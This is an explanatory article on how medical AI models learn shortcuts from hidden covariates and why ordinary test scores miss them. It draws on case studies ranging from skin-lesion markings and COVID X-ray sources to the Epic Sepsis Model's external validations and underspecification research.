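Doctors often leave signs of what they suspect. A dermatologist may draw on the skin around a mole that looks dangerous, for instance, so ink in a photograph can be a clue to cancer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, a report from August 2026, one model learned this association and produced 40% more false positives when an image showed such markings. (The article does not say whether this is a relative increase or a rise of 40 percentage points.)

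Rulers can have the same effect, because clinics use them to track how a tumour grows. In the article, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins University imagines applying a model trained on such pictures to smartphone photographs. Without a ruler in the photograph, a patient with melanoma might get too low a score. Ink on a harmless mole would cause the opposite error. The chest drains that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung are another trace of this kind.

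Health records also contain hidden variables, such as when a laboratory test was ordered. Badgeley and colleagues cite work by Agniel and colleagues, who found that for 68% of the tests associated with mortality, the timing of the order predicted death better than the result did. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test. This makes sense, since a blood test in the middle of the night suggests that somebody was worried about the patient. But if a hospital starts testing every patient at night, the hour will no longer be a useful clue, even if its patients' health hasn't changed.

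### Positive and negative cases from different places

Some datasets make a shortcut easy to learn because of how their makers assembled them. In the best-known example, COVID-19, developers who needed X-rays quickly often took images of infected patients from one collection and images of other patients from another. If every positive case comes from one source and every negative case from the other, a rule that uses only the source has an AUC of 1.

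In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined COVID-19 detectors trained on such data and concluded in their title that AI "selects shortcuts over signal". *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) cites their study for its finding on watermarks in the X-rays. Haynes and colleagues removed the lungs from the images, and COVID-19 classifiers could still tell healthy patients from ill ones.

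Models that read tumour slides may also use hidden variables, but the evidence is less direct. *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology* (Khang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that predicted mutations in lung cancer from microscope images. Later analyses suggested that the model might have used confounders, or that copies of the same samples might have been in both the training and the test data. Duplicates are a separate problem from confounders, because they inflate a score even if all the slides come from one hospital. The paper also lists staining and site-specific signatures among the possible shortcuts. The pathology models that strongly encoded the medical centre show that such signatures are easy to find. By the same reasoning as in the photoacoustic experiment, that alone does not show that a cancer prediction depends on them.

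### Hiding the part of the image that should matter

Removing the lungs is an example of masking, in which researchers black out the part of the image that a doctor would need. If the model still does well, it must be getting information from somewhere else. Masking has a big advantage over the tests above because nobody needs to guess the shortcut in advance.

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) made five versions of each of 93,203 chest X-rays and 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye: the full image, two with the important region hidden, and two with everything else hidden. In each pair, one mask followed the region's outline and the other was a rectangle, which also hid the region's shape. They trained separate networks on each version.

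Networks trained and tested on chest X-rays with the lungs hidden, along with everything else in the rectangle around them, still detected pneumonia with an AUC of at least 0.74. A simple classifier given only the patient's year of birth and sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60, so those variables can't explain the whole result. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on full images also did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, they were close to chance or below it for three of the conditions, including pneumonia.

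Some of these results can be explained without hidden variables. An enlarged heart was one of the five conditions, and the heart lies outside the lung mask. Fluid around the lungs can also remain visible at the mask's edge. Images showing only the lungs on a black background are unlike the training data, which could lower even a sound model's score. The pneumonia results are harder to explain this way, because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs. But masking doesn't reveal which clue the networks used instead. It could be a label in a corner, a tube or the patient's posture.

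The eye photographs gave no clear sign of a shortcut. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks had an AUC of 0.78 when given only the disc and 0.68 when given the full image. The AUC fell to 0.58 with the disc hidden and 0.44 with the whole rectangle around it hidden. This is roughly what we would expect from a model that relies on the disc.

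A shortcut can also lie inside the relevant part of the image, in this case the optic disc. The size of the disc alone does not indicate glaucoma, so Sourget and colleagues tested the effect of size by changing how much of the area around the disc was visible. When they enlarged the visible area slightly for the glaucoma images only, the AUC of the disc-only network rose to 1.0. The network was evidently very sensitive to size, which the main test had not revealed. Masking would also fail to reveal a colour difference between cameras if it affected the disc as much as the rest of the eye.

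### Screening a dataset before training a model

G-AUDIT, a method from Drenkow and colleagues at Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration, looks for likely shortcuts without needing a diagnostic model. *Data AUDIT* (2023) introduced the approach for medical images, and G-AUDIT extends it to text and tables. For each recorded attribute, such as the clinic or the patient's age, it calculates two quantities. *Utility* measures how much the attribute reveals about the label, and *detectability* measures how much the input reveals about the attribute. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both are high.

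Utility is the mutual information between the attribute A and the label Y:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, which measures how uncertain the label is, and H(Y|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the attribute. In the pneumonia data from Mount Sinai and NIH, for example, learning which hospital took the X-ray reduces the uncertainty about the label by about a third, from 0.48 to 0.32 bits.

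G-AUDIT measures detectability by training a separate model to predict the attribute from the input and comparing its predictions with the recorded values on held-out cases. But if a cancer clinic supplied most of the cancer images, this model could guess the clinic by recognising cancer. When the disease causes the appearance of the image, G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate predictor for each label, using only cases with that label.

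The correction would be a mistake if the inputs cause the outcome. Suppose a disease and an unrelated injury can each kill a patient. Among patients who died, those without an injury are more likely to have had the disease. Looking only at cases with the same outcome would therefore create a correlation between disease and injury that doesn't exist in the population. The audit thus needs an assumption about what causes what.

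Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to a public collection of 25,331 skin lesion images, for the task of telling malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
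| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes at the top have nothing to do with the patient. Height and width probably stand in for the camera or the clinic. The researchers had shrunk every image to the same size before the audit, but the original dimensions were still detectable. Skin colour was fairly easy to detect but had no utility in this dataset, so it offered no shortcut to the label. (A model could still be less accurate on darker skin for other reasons, such as having seen too little of it.)

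A utility of 0.05 is small but not necessarily harmless, and the scale is hard to compare across datasets. To translate utility into a loss of accuracy, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to the images, made it as informative as the real attributes, and trained a model. They then reversed the relationship between the mark and the disease in a test set, and the AUC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since the mark was always visible and a relationship would rarely reverse completely at a new clinic.

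One study tested models that detect stigmatising language about patients in 5,201 extracts from medical records. The clinical specialty was more useful than the patient's race or sex in two of the three tasks. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients at the hospital studied were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relies on the specialty may still make different errors for different groups.

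The audit can't show whether an attribute is a legitimate clue. In a third dataset, of 34,386 intensive-care records, ventilator use and a missing temperature were both highly detectable. Patients on ventilators are often in more danger, so a model of mortality arguably should use that fact. The case for using a missing temperature is much weaker. Somebody who knows the hospital has to judge each attribute. The audit also covers only recorded attributes, so it would miss a ruler if nobody had recorded its presence.

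### When the question gives away the answer

When general-purpose AI models answer written questions about images, the wording of the question can be a hidden covariate. Text-only tests had the same problem years earlier. In natural language inference, a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes research from 2018 showing that models could exploit patterns in the second sentence without reading the first.

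*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on questions about images, but with the images removed. Across three medical benchmarks and three general ones, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. They also often described the missing image in detail. Newer models have since replaced all four.

One of the general benchmarks was MMMU-Pro, which has 1,730 multiple-choice questions from 30 academic subjects. Its makers had tried to filter out questions that a text-only model could solve, but GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the 1,730 (48%) correctly without the images, compared with 76% with them. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy, but guessing among the four options would give 25%. Above that level, the model kept 23 of 51 percentage points, or 45%. This is still a lot for a test of vision, but the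 raw figures overstate the problem.

The same caution applies to Asadi and colleagues' proposal to delete every question that any tested model can answer blind. With three models, this removed 75% of MMMU-Pro. If the three had guessed randomly and independently, at least one would have been right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions, so luck alone could account for much of the loss.

Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. Without seeing the X-rays, it outscored the leading multimodal models on held-out questions and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck can't explain this result, so the benchmark's questions, including the held-out ones, must contain patterns that reveal the answers.

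Developers can reduce such patterns. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark about brain scans, balanced the answers and removed dataset names from the questions. Text-only accuracy fell to 44.6%, about 5 percentage points above chance. On two older medical benchmarks, accuracy without images was 24 and 27 points above chance, taking the higher score on each from Gemini 2.5 Pro and a rule based on the most common answer.

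### Changing the image and keeping the question

A model that can answer without an image may still use the image when it has one. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) by keeping each question and swapping in another patient's X-ray. For example, if a model correctly answered whether there was fluid around the lungs, it should change its answer when the new X-ray has the opposite label and keep it when the label is the same.

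Five openly available vision-language models and three comparison systems answered 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Gemma 4 changed 54% of its correct answers when the label changed and 22% when it did not. A perfect reader would score 100% and 0%. The difference between the two figures measures how well the answers follow the label. It was between 23 and 31 percentage points for three of the models and 1.4 points for Mistral Small 4, with an interval that included zero. LLaVA-Med, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question, whatever the image.

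These differences were not visible in the accuracy scores. A medical language model that never received an image scored 55.3% overall, higher than LLaVA-Med and Mistral Small 4. On one group of 452 questions, it scored 91.8% and beat every vision-language model that used the image, because the correct answer was always yes. Experts could get most of the answers from the images. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

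Swapping has a weakness because another patient's X-ray differs in more than the disease. If sicker patients tend to have a different kind of image, a model that relies on the kind of image will also change its answer when the label changes. Lotfinia and colleagues checked one such variable by repeating the analysis on X-rays taken from the same direction. The models stayed in the same categories, but the researchers could not check every such variable this way.

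Editing the original image or question avoids this problem, because almost everything else stays the same. When Wang and colleagues removed arrows, circles and similar hints from 200 medical images, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 mini fell by 3.6 percentage points. Some other models' explanations frequently mentioned the hints, but those models lost little accuracy without them, so a model's explanation is a poor guide to what it used. In another 306 questions, the correct option was longer or more specific than the rest. Making the options more alike in these respects lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average across 17 model configurations. An AI model wrote the edits, so they may have made some questions harder in other ways, although reviewers judged most of a sample medically valid.

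The most direct edit is to erase the lesion from the image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) reports that models can give the same answer after this edit. The models tested, in October 2026, included GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5. The images came from public datasets, so the models may have seen the originals in training. An unchanged answer could therefore come from memory as well as from other clues in the picture.

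## How much does performance change when a model is moved?

In radiology, most algorithms do worse on data from another source than on their own test data, though often only slightly. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) compared internal and external scores for 86 algorithms from 83 studies. The external score was lower for 70 of them (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it was lower by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). Yu and colleagues call a fall of 0.10 or more "substantial", such as a drop in AUC from 0.90 to 0.80.

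If moving an algorithm made no difference, about half would still score lower elsewhere by chance, but 81% did, which is too many for chance alone. Some of the drops may come from selection, because developers who try several versions and publish the one with the best internal score are partly choosing a lucky result, and the luck does not carry over to a second test. Yu and colleagues found no study features associated with larger drops, so a hospital can't use their review to predict which algorithms will fail.

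Reviews from 2026 found similarly mixed results in narrower fields. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose from 96.4% to 98.2% at a new hospital, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78. A model of handwriting and movement fell from a balanced accuracy of about 82% to between 38% and 65% on languages left out of its training. (Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%.) *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review on an eye cancer, found only three external validations. The AUC rose in two of them, from 0.864 to 0.931 and from 0.849 to 0.861, and fell from 0.885 to 0.880 in the third.

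### The Epic Sepsis Model

Most models in reviews like these are tested only once or twice. The Epic Sepsis Model has been tested many more times, which makes it easier to see why its performance varies. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software to American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gives every patient a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

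Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alarms for 18% of all hospitalisations and caught 33% of the sepsis cases, whereas choosing 18% of patients at random would have caught 18%. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

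The fall from Epic's figure is between 0.13 and 0.20, but the Michigan researchers changed how they measured performance as well as the hospital. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one American health authorities use, and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought it had measured something less useful.

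A later Michigan study of about 77,000 patients measured how much the timing matters. The university describes it in *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions*. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay. For the same model, hospital and patients, it fell to 0.62 when the researchers used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53 when they used only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood.

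Jenna Wiens, who co-wrote the study, suspects that some of the model's inputs encode clinicians' concern about a patient, just as the hour of a blood test can show that someone was worried. That would explain the pattern well, but patients are also less ill before anyone orders a culture. Their symptoms are then harder to detect, which would lower the AUC even for a model that used no such inputs. In either case, the model gave almost no warning before the doctors had acted.

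### Nine hospitals and one meta-analysis

The model's performance also differed between hospitals in the same network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, and the AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

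The AUCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals with the most sepsis (about 12% of encounters), and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the least (4.0% and 4.8%). A higher prevalence doesn't lower an AUC by itself, so prevalence is probably a proxy for something else, such as sicker patients who all look somewhat septic. The correlation between prevalence and AUC also depends heavily on the two hospitals with the lowest AUCs. It is about −0.8 across all nine hospitals, but only about −0.2 without those two.

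Patel and colleagues combined 22 studies of Epic's tools, covering over 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. They pooled the results for five models.

| Epic model | Studies | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled external AUC | Range of external results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 7 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
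| End-of-life care | 3 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration model, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, kept its score on average, although individual results varied widely. The sepsis model did much worse than Epic reported, but its pooled AUC of 0.65 covers fewer places than the size of the review suggests, because two of the three studies come from Michigan and the third from the nine-hospital network.

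The end-of-life result depends heavily on who the patients were. Two of the three studies included only people with cancer and found AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The third covered 215,731 people aged 65 or older and found an AUC of 0.82. Ranking patients by their risk of dying is harder when all of them are seriously ill. Even so, 0.82 is well below Epic's 0.89.

Patel and colleagues suggest several causes for the gaps, including overfitting, differences between populations and changes over time. They also mention the thresholds that hospitals choose, but a threshold can't directly change an AUC. They warn that researchers may be less likely to publish poor results, which would mean the true averages are even lower.

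### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic replied that most of these studies had tested its first-generation models. In TechTarget's article *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, a spokesperson said that the current sepsis model has built-in localisation, so a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients, and pointed to an independent validation in four health systems.

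The reply is accurate, but many hospitals still used the old model. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the second version and more than 100 organisations still using the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures. The validation covers 227,091 encounters, and all four systems had retrained the model locally before they switched it on.

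| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the second version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Wong and colleagues also ran the first version silently on the same patients, using the same definition of sepsis. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the second version did better at every site. The improvement therefore can't come from easier patients or a more generous definition. The second version also seems to depend less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the researchers moved the cut-off to the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis).

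Each hospital had trained its own copy of the second version, so the study doesn't show that the model can be moved to another hospital without retraining. The locally trained copies did work on later patients at the same hospitals, but their AUCs still differed by 0.10, and their scores weren't comparable. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory one of 37. The researchers also had to exclude between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available, and the model is unreliable without one.

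In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested a copy without local training at three hospitals around Boston. Its AUC was 0.86, within the range of the localised copies. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new design rather than retraining. But the patients and the exact definition of sepsis differed between the two studies, and nobody in either study ran both copies side by side.

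### Models that kept their performance

Duke Health's Sepsis Watch model scored well when tested at another health system. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025), Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters at the emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites.

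The Summa test took place only in emergency departments, where sepsis appears to be easier to predict than on hospital wards, so these numbers do not show that Sepsis Watch transfers better than Epic's model. A fair comparison would run both models on the same patients.

A model for delirium, a sudden state of confusion common among older hospital patients, also performed nearly as well at a second hospital. Its developers at Mount Sinai Hospital ran it live at Mount Sinai Morningside without retraining it. According to Yesil's (2026) summary, *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing*, the AUC was 0.91 at Morningside and 0.94 at the original hospital, even though Morningside's patients were older and differed in their diagnoses and rates of dementia. About 26% of the patients the model flagged at Morningside had delirium, compared with 19% at the original hospital.

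Both hospitals belong to the same health system, so this was a fairly small change of setting. The live test may also have overstated the model's performance. A specially trained team assesses each patient the model flags, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Model Improves Delirium Prediction, Leading to Better Health Outcomes*. Staff may therefore find more of the delirium in patients with high scores and miss some in patients with low scores, which would raise the AUC. The monthly detection rate at Morningside rose from 9% to 20% after the model was introduced.

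*Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2026 review of 29 studies, found that more complex models did not consistently perform better in new settings. Few of the models in the review had been tested prospectively.

### When AI agents build the models

AI agents can now develop medical models on their own, from inspecting the data to submitting predictions. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 15 prediction tasks in *Auto-MD-bench*. Five of the tasks had a population shift, meaning that the test patients came from a different period, hospital or patient group than the training patients. For each of these five, they divided the score by the score on a matching task without the shift. They first rescaled AUCs so that chance counted as 0, which turns an AUC of 0.875 into 0.75. They also trained a simple model with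 fixed settings on every task for comparison.

| Task with a population shift | Simple model | Codex | Same test patients as in the matching task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer deaths, later period | 99% | 103% | Yes |
| Deaths in intensive care, new hospitals | 99% | 100% | Yes |
| Breast cancer recurrence or death, from a cohort to a clinical trial | 100% | 99% | No |
| Sepsis, new hospital | 52% | 52% | No |
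| Sepsis, new hospital, with 500 labelled local patients | 65% | 67% | No |

Codex, a general coding agent from OpenAI, was one of the two strongest agents. Across all four agents, the figure for sepsis at a new hospital ranged from 41% to 63%. The simple model lost about as much as Codex, so the loss probably comes mainly from the task rather than from the agents' mistakes.

The last column affects how to interpret these losses. In the intensive-care task, the researchers tested two sets of models on the same 11,133 stays, and only one set was trained on other patients from those hospitals. Leaving those hospitals out of training made almost no difference. In the sepsis task, the test patients also differed, and the models had 20,336 training patients instead of 32,268. The new hospital's patients may simply have been harder to predict. The sepsis score also rewards early alarms and penalises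 false ones, so a badly chosen threshold can lower it even if the model ranks patients well by risk.

Even so, moving the model seems to cause some of the loss. Adding 500 labelled patients from the new hospital raised Codex's score from 0.231 to 0.299 on the same test patients, and the simple model's from 0.199 to 0.248. One agent, AI Scientist v2, did worse with the extra data, but only some of its runs produced valid predictions.

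The agents also produced models with similar main scores but very different calibration. On a task with diabetes patients and no population shift, two models had AUCs of 0.670 and 0.671 but average calibration errors of 0.006 and 0.154. When Zhou and colleagues told the agents to aim for good calibration as well as a high AUC, the mean calibration error on this task fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the AUC hardly changed.

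### Why a drop does not prove there is a hidden covariate

Even a model that uses no shortcut can score lower at a new hospital, for instance because the outcome is defined differently there. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a locally trained copy of the second version of Epic's model against three common definitions of sepsis, using the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham each time. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. A model moved from a hospital that used the most favourable definition to one that used the least favourable would seem to lose 0.09 in AUC.

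Case mix, the range of patients and illnesses that a hospital sees, can have an even larger effect. With the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUC was 0.92 for patients who went home from the emergency department but only 0.75 for those admitted from it. The overall figure is high partly because about half of the pairs used to calculate it compare an admitted patient with sepsis to someone who went home without it, and such pairs are usually easy to rank. A hospital that tested the same model only on admitted patients would find a much lower AUC.

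Besides choosing cut-offs, as in the Michigan study, evaluators must decide what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues obtained their AUC of 0.86 by taking one score per hospitalisation, the highest in the eight hours before sepsis or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. When they instead tested how well each hour's score predicted the onset of sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. The first method favours the model because it ignores false alarms that come long before sepsis begins, and because patients without sepsis typically stayed for less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm.

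The remaining alternative explanation is overfitting, which internal validation can check for. If a model does well on new patients from the source population but badly elsewhere, overfitting to individual cases is not the main cause. Such overfitting is unlikely to explain the performance drop in Epic's first sepsis model, a fairly simple regression fitted to over 400,000 encounters, though the model could still have learned patterns specific to the three health systems that supplied its data.

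To separate these causes, researchers need to change one thing at a time. Suppose a model has an AUC of 0.85 at its original hospital and 0.72 at a new one (these numbers are invented). The researchers first apply the original definition and timing to the new hospital's patients, which raises the AUC there to 0.76. Next, they reweight the original hospital's test patients so that their ages, diagnoses and routes of admission match the new hospital's, which lowers the original hospital's AUC to 0.80. These two steps shrink the gap from 0.13 to 0.04 without changing the model.

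They can then train a second model on the new hospital's own records, with the same inputs and a similar number of cases, and test both models on the same new patients. If the local model also scores 0.76, those patients' outcomes are probably just harder to predict from these inputs. If it scores 0.80, the local data contain something useful that the original model lacks. A hidden covariate is a plausible cause, but so is a real difference in medical care, such as a better treatment that makes a recorded diagnosis less dangerous. The weighting also adjusts only for recorded variables. If the new hospital has more frail patients and nobody recorded frailty, then frailty is a hidden covariate and the weighting misses that difference in case mix.

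Changing only the suspected variable gives more direct evidence. Zech and colleagues did this by varying how pneumonia cases were divided between two hospitals.

Stable performance doesn't rule out a shortcut either, since some shortcuts, like the portable X-rays, work at most hospitals. If evaluators had included scores from the whole hospital stay, Epic's first sepsis model might have had a high AUC at many hospitals while rarely alerting doctors to sepsis they didn't already suspect.

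## Why do ordinary test results fail to show the problem?

Before releasing a model, developers usually test it on held-out cases and compare its score with those of other models. Some also test it at another site or check which parts of an image it responds to. A model that depends on a hidden covariate can pass all of these checks.

### Held-out cases contain the same shortcut

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, built a shortcut into photographs of cats and dogs by putting the same translucent watermark on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images. They then trained networks to tell the animals apart. For comparison, they trained other networks on balanced data, with the watermark on half the images of each animal, and on images without watermarks. They tested every network on held-out images of all three kinds.

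| Training images | AUC, watermark linked to dogs | AUC, watermark balanced | AUC, no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark linked to dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermark balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

A developer who had only the first kind of image and split them randomly into training and test sets would see the score of 0.92, the highest in the table. The test images have watermarks in the same proportions as the training images, so the shortcut works equally well on both. A rule based only on the watermark would have an AUC of 0.80 on these images and 0.50 on the balanced ones.

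Removing the watermark altogether did less harm than balancing it, probably because its absence lowers the "dog" score of every image and so leaves much of the ranking intact. On balanced data, some cats have the watermark and some dogs lack it, so the network often ranks a cat above a dog.

### Models with equal scores can behave differently

The watermark raised the test score, so training favoured it. But a model may also rely on a shortcut that doesn't raise its test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the source population. Some of these models might rely mainly on signs of disease and others partly on the scanner. Because their test scores are the same, which kind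 the developer gets is largely luck.

The simplest example in the paper is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns. Each infected person initially infects β others per day and stays infectious for D days on average, so early case numbers grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Suppose the early data show a growth rate of 0.2 per day (the numbers here are invented). An infection with β = 0.3 and D = 10 fits, because 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, but one with β = 0.7 and D = 2 fits equally well, because 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Testing the two versions on held-out days from the same early phase would not show which is correct. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first version, compared with less than 5% in the second.

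A neural network can have millions of parameters, and training starts them at partly random values that depend on a number called the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies of the same networks, in most cases changing only the seed. They compared the copies on ordinary test data and on *stress tests*, which check how a model behaves on particular groups or after a specific change to the data.

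Fifty copies of an image classifier had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. The copies that did slightly better on ordinary photographs were not reliably better on the altered ones. Copies of a larger network trained on far more images were more accurate, but their standard deviation also rose, from 0.1 points on ordinary photographs to 1.9 points on photographs with very low contrast.

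Copies can also differ in how much they rely on stereotypes. The researchers trained 100 copies of a language model to identify whom a pronoun refers to, and all were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then measured how strongly each copy's tendency to link "she" or "he" to an occupation correlated with the real share of women in that occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy.

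In a medical example, 15 networks that predicted acute kidney injury from the records of American veterans scored similarly on the ordinary test. The researchers then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that doctors don't need to diagnose kidney injury. These changes mainly affect information about hospital routine, although the removed tests also carry some information about the patient's health. The networks' scores fell and spread further apart, and one network was far more sensitive to the changes than another that differed only in its random seed. A preliminary version that never received the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test, so the networks had not needed that information to score well.

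Some of the evidence is weaker. The performance of ten copies of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test, but only 287 images came from that type of camera. For a skin-disease model, accuracy within most skin types varied no more between copies than chance would explain.

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that the results of a stress test apply to the particular trained copy tested, not to the method that produced it. A model that passes external validation may therefore behave differently at the external site after a developer retrains it, even on the same data.

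### An overall score can hide a failing group

A model can have a good average score and still work badly for some patients. In 2020, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues described this problem in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. *Hidden stratification* means that the data contain unlabelled subgroups on which the model performs differently. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a model may miss a rare, aggressive kind while its average score stays high.

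The paper's most worrying example is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays and noticed that many of the cases it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. (The weighted average of the last two is about 0.91, so the three figures probably don't use exactly the same comparison images.) At a threshold that gave false alarms on half of the X-rays without a collapsed lung, the network missed about 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

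Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and are at almost no further risk from the collapsed lung, but an untreated collapsed lung can be fatal. The network therefore did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. A hospital using it to screen X-rays for untreated cases should expect an AUC closer to 0.77 than 0.87.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report relative performance differences of over 20% on clinically important subgroups. In this example, the AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain, 22% higher than the 0.77 for those without. But relative differences in AUC understate the gap, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The network exceeded chance by 0.44 for patients with a drain and by only 0.27 for those without.

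The paper identifies four reasons a model can do badly on a group: the model uses a shortcut, the group is rare, its labels are unreliable, or its signs are hard to see. To test the effect of rarity, the researchers removed three quarters of the dolphins from a training set of everyday images. Accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by 4 percentage points, but accuracy on dolphins fell by 14.

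Even the hip-fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which had passed the matching test, detected only 90% of the 38 subtle fractures, compared with 98% of fractures overall. The few subtle fractures it missed hardly affect the overall rate because that rate is calculated over 643 fractures.

Small groups can also have low scores by chance. In the collection of everyday images, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subgroup labels within each broad class and found that the variation between subgroups fell by 66%, so about a third of the variation would have appeared even with meaningless groups. Reporting results by group would have revealed the problem with chest drains only if someone had recorded the drains. Algorithms can search for failing groups without such records, though not reliably.

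### Accuracy on the line

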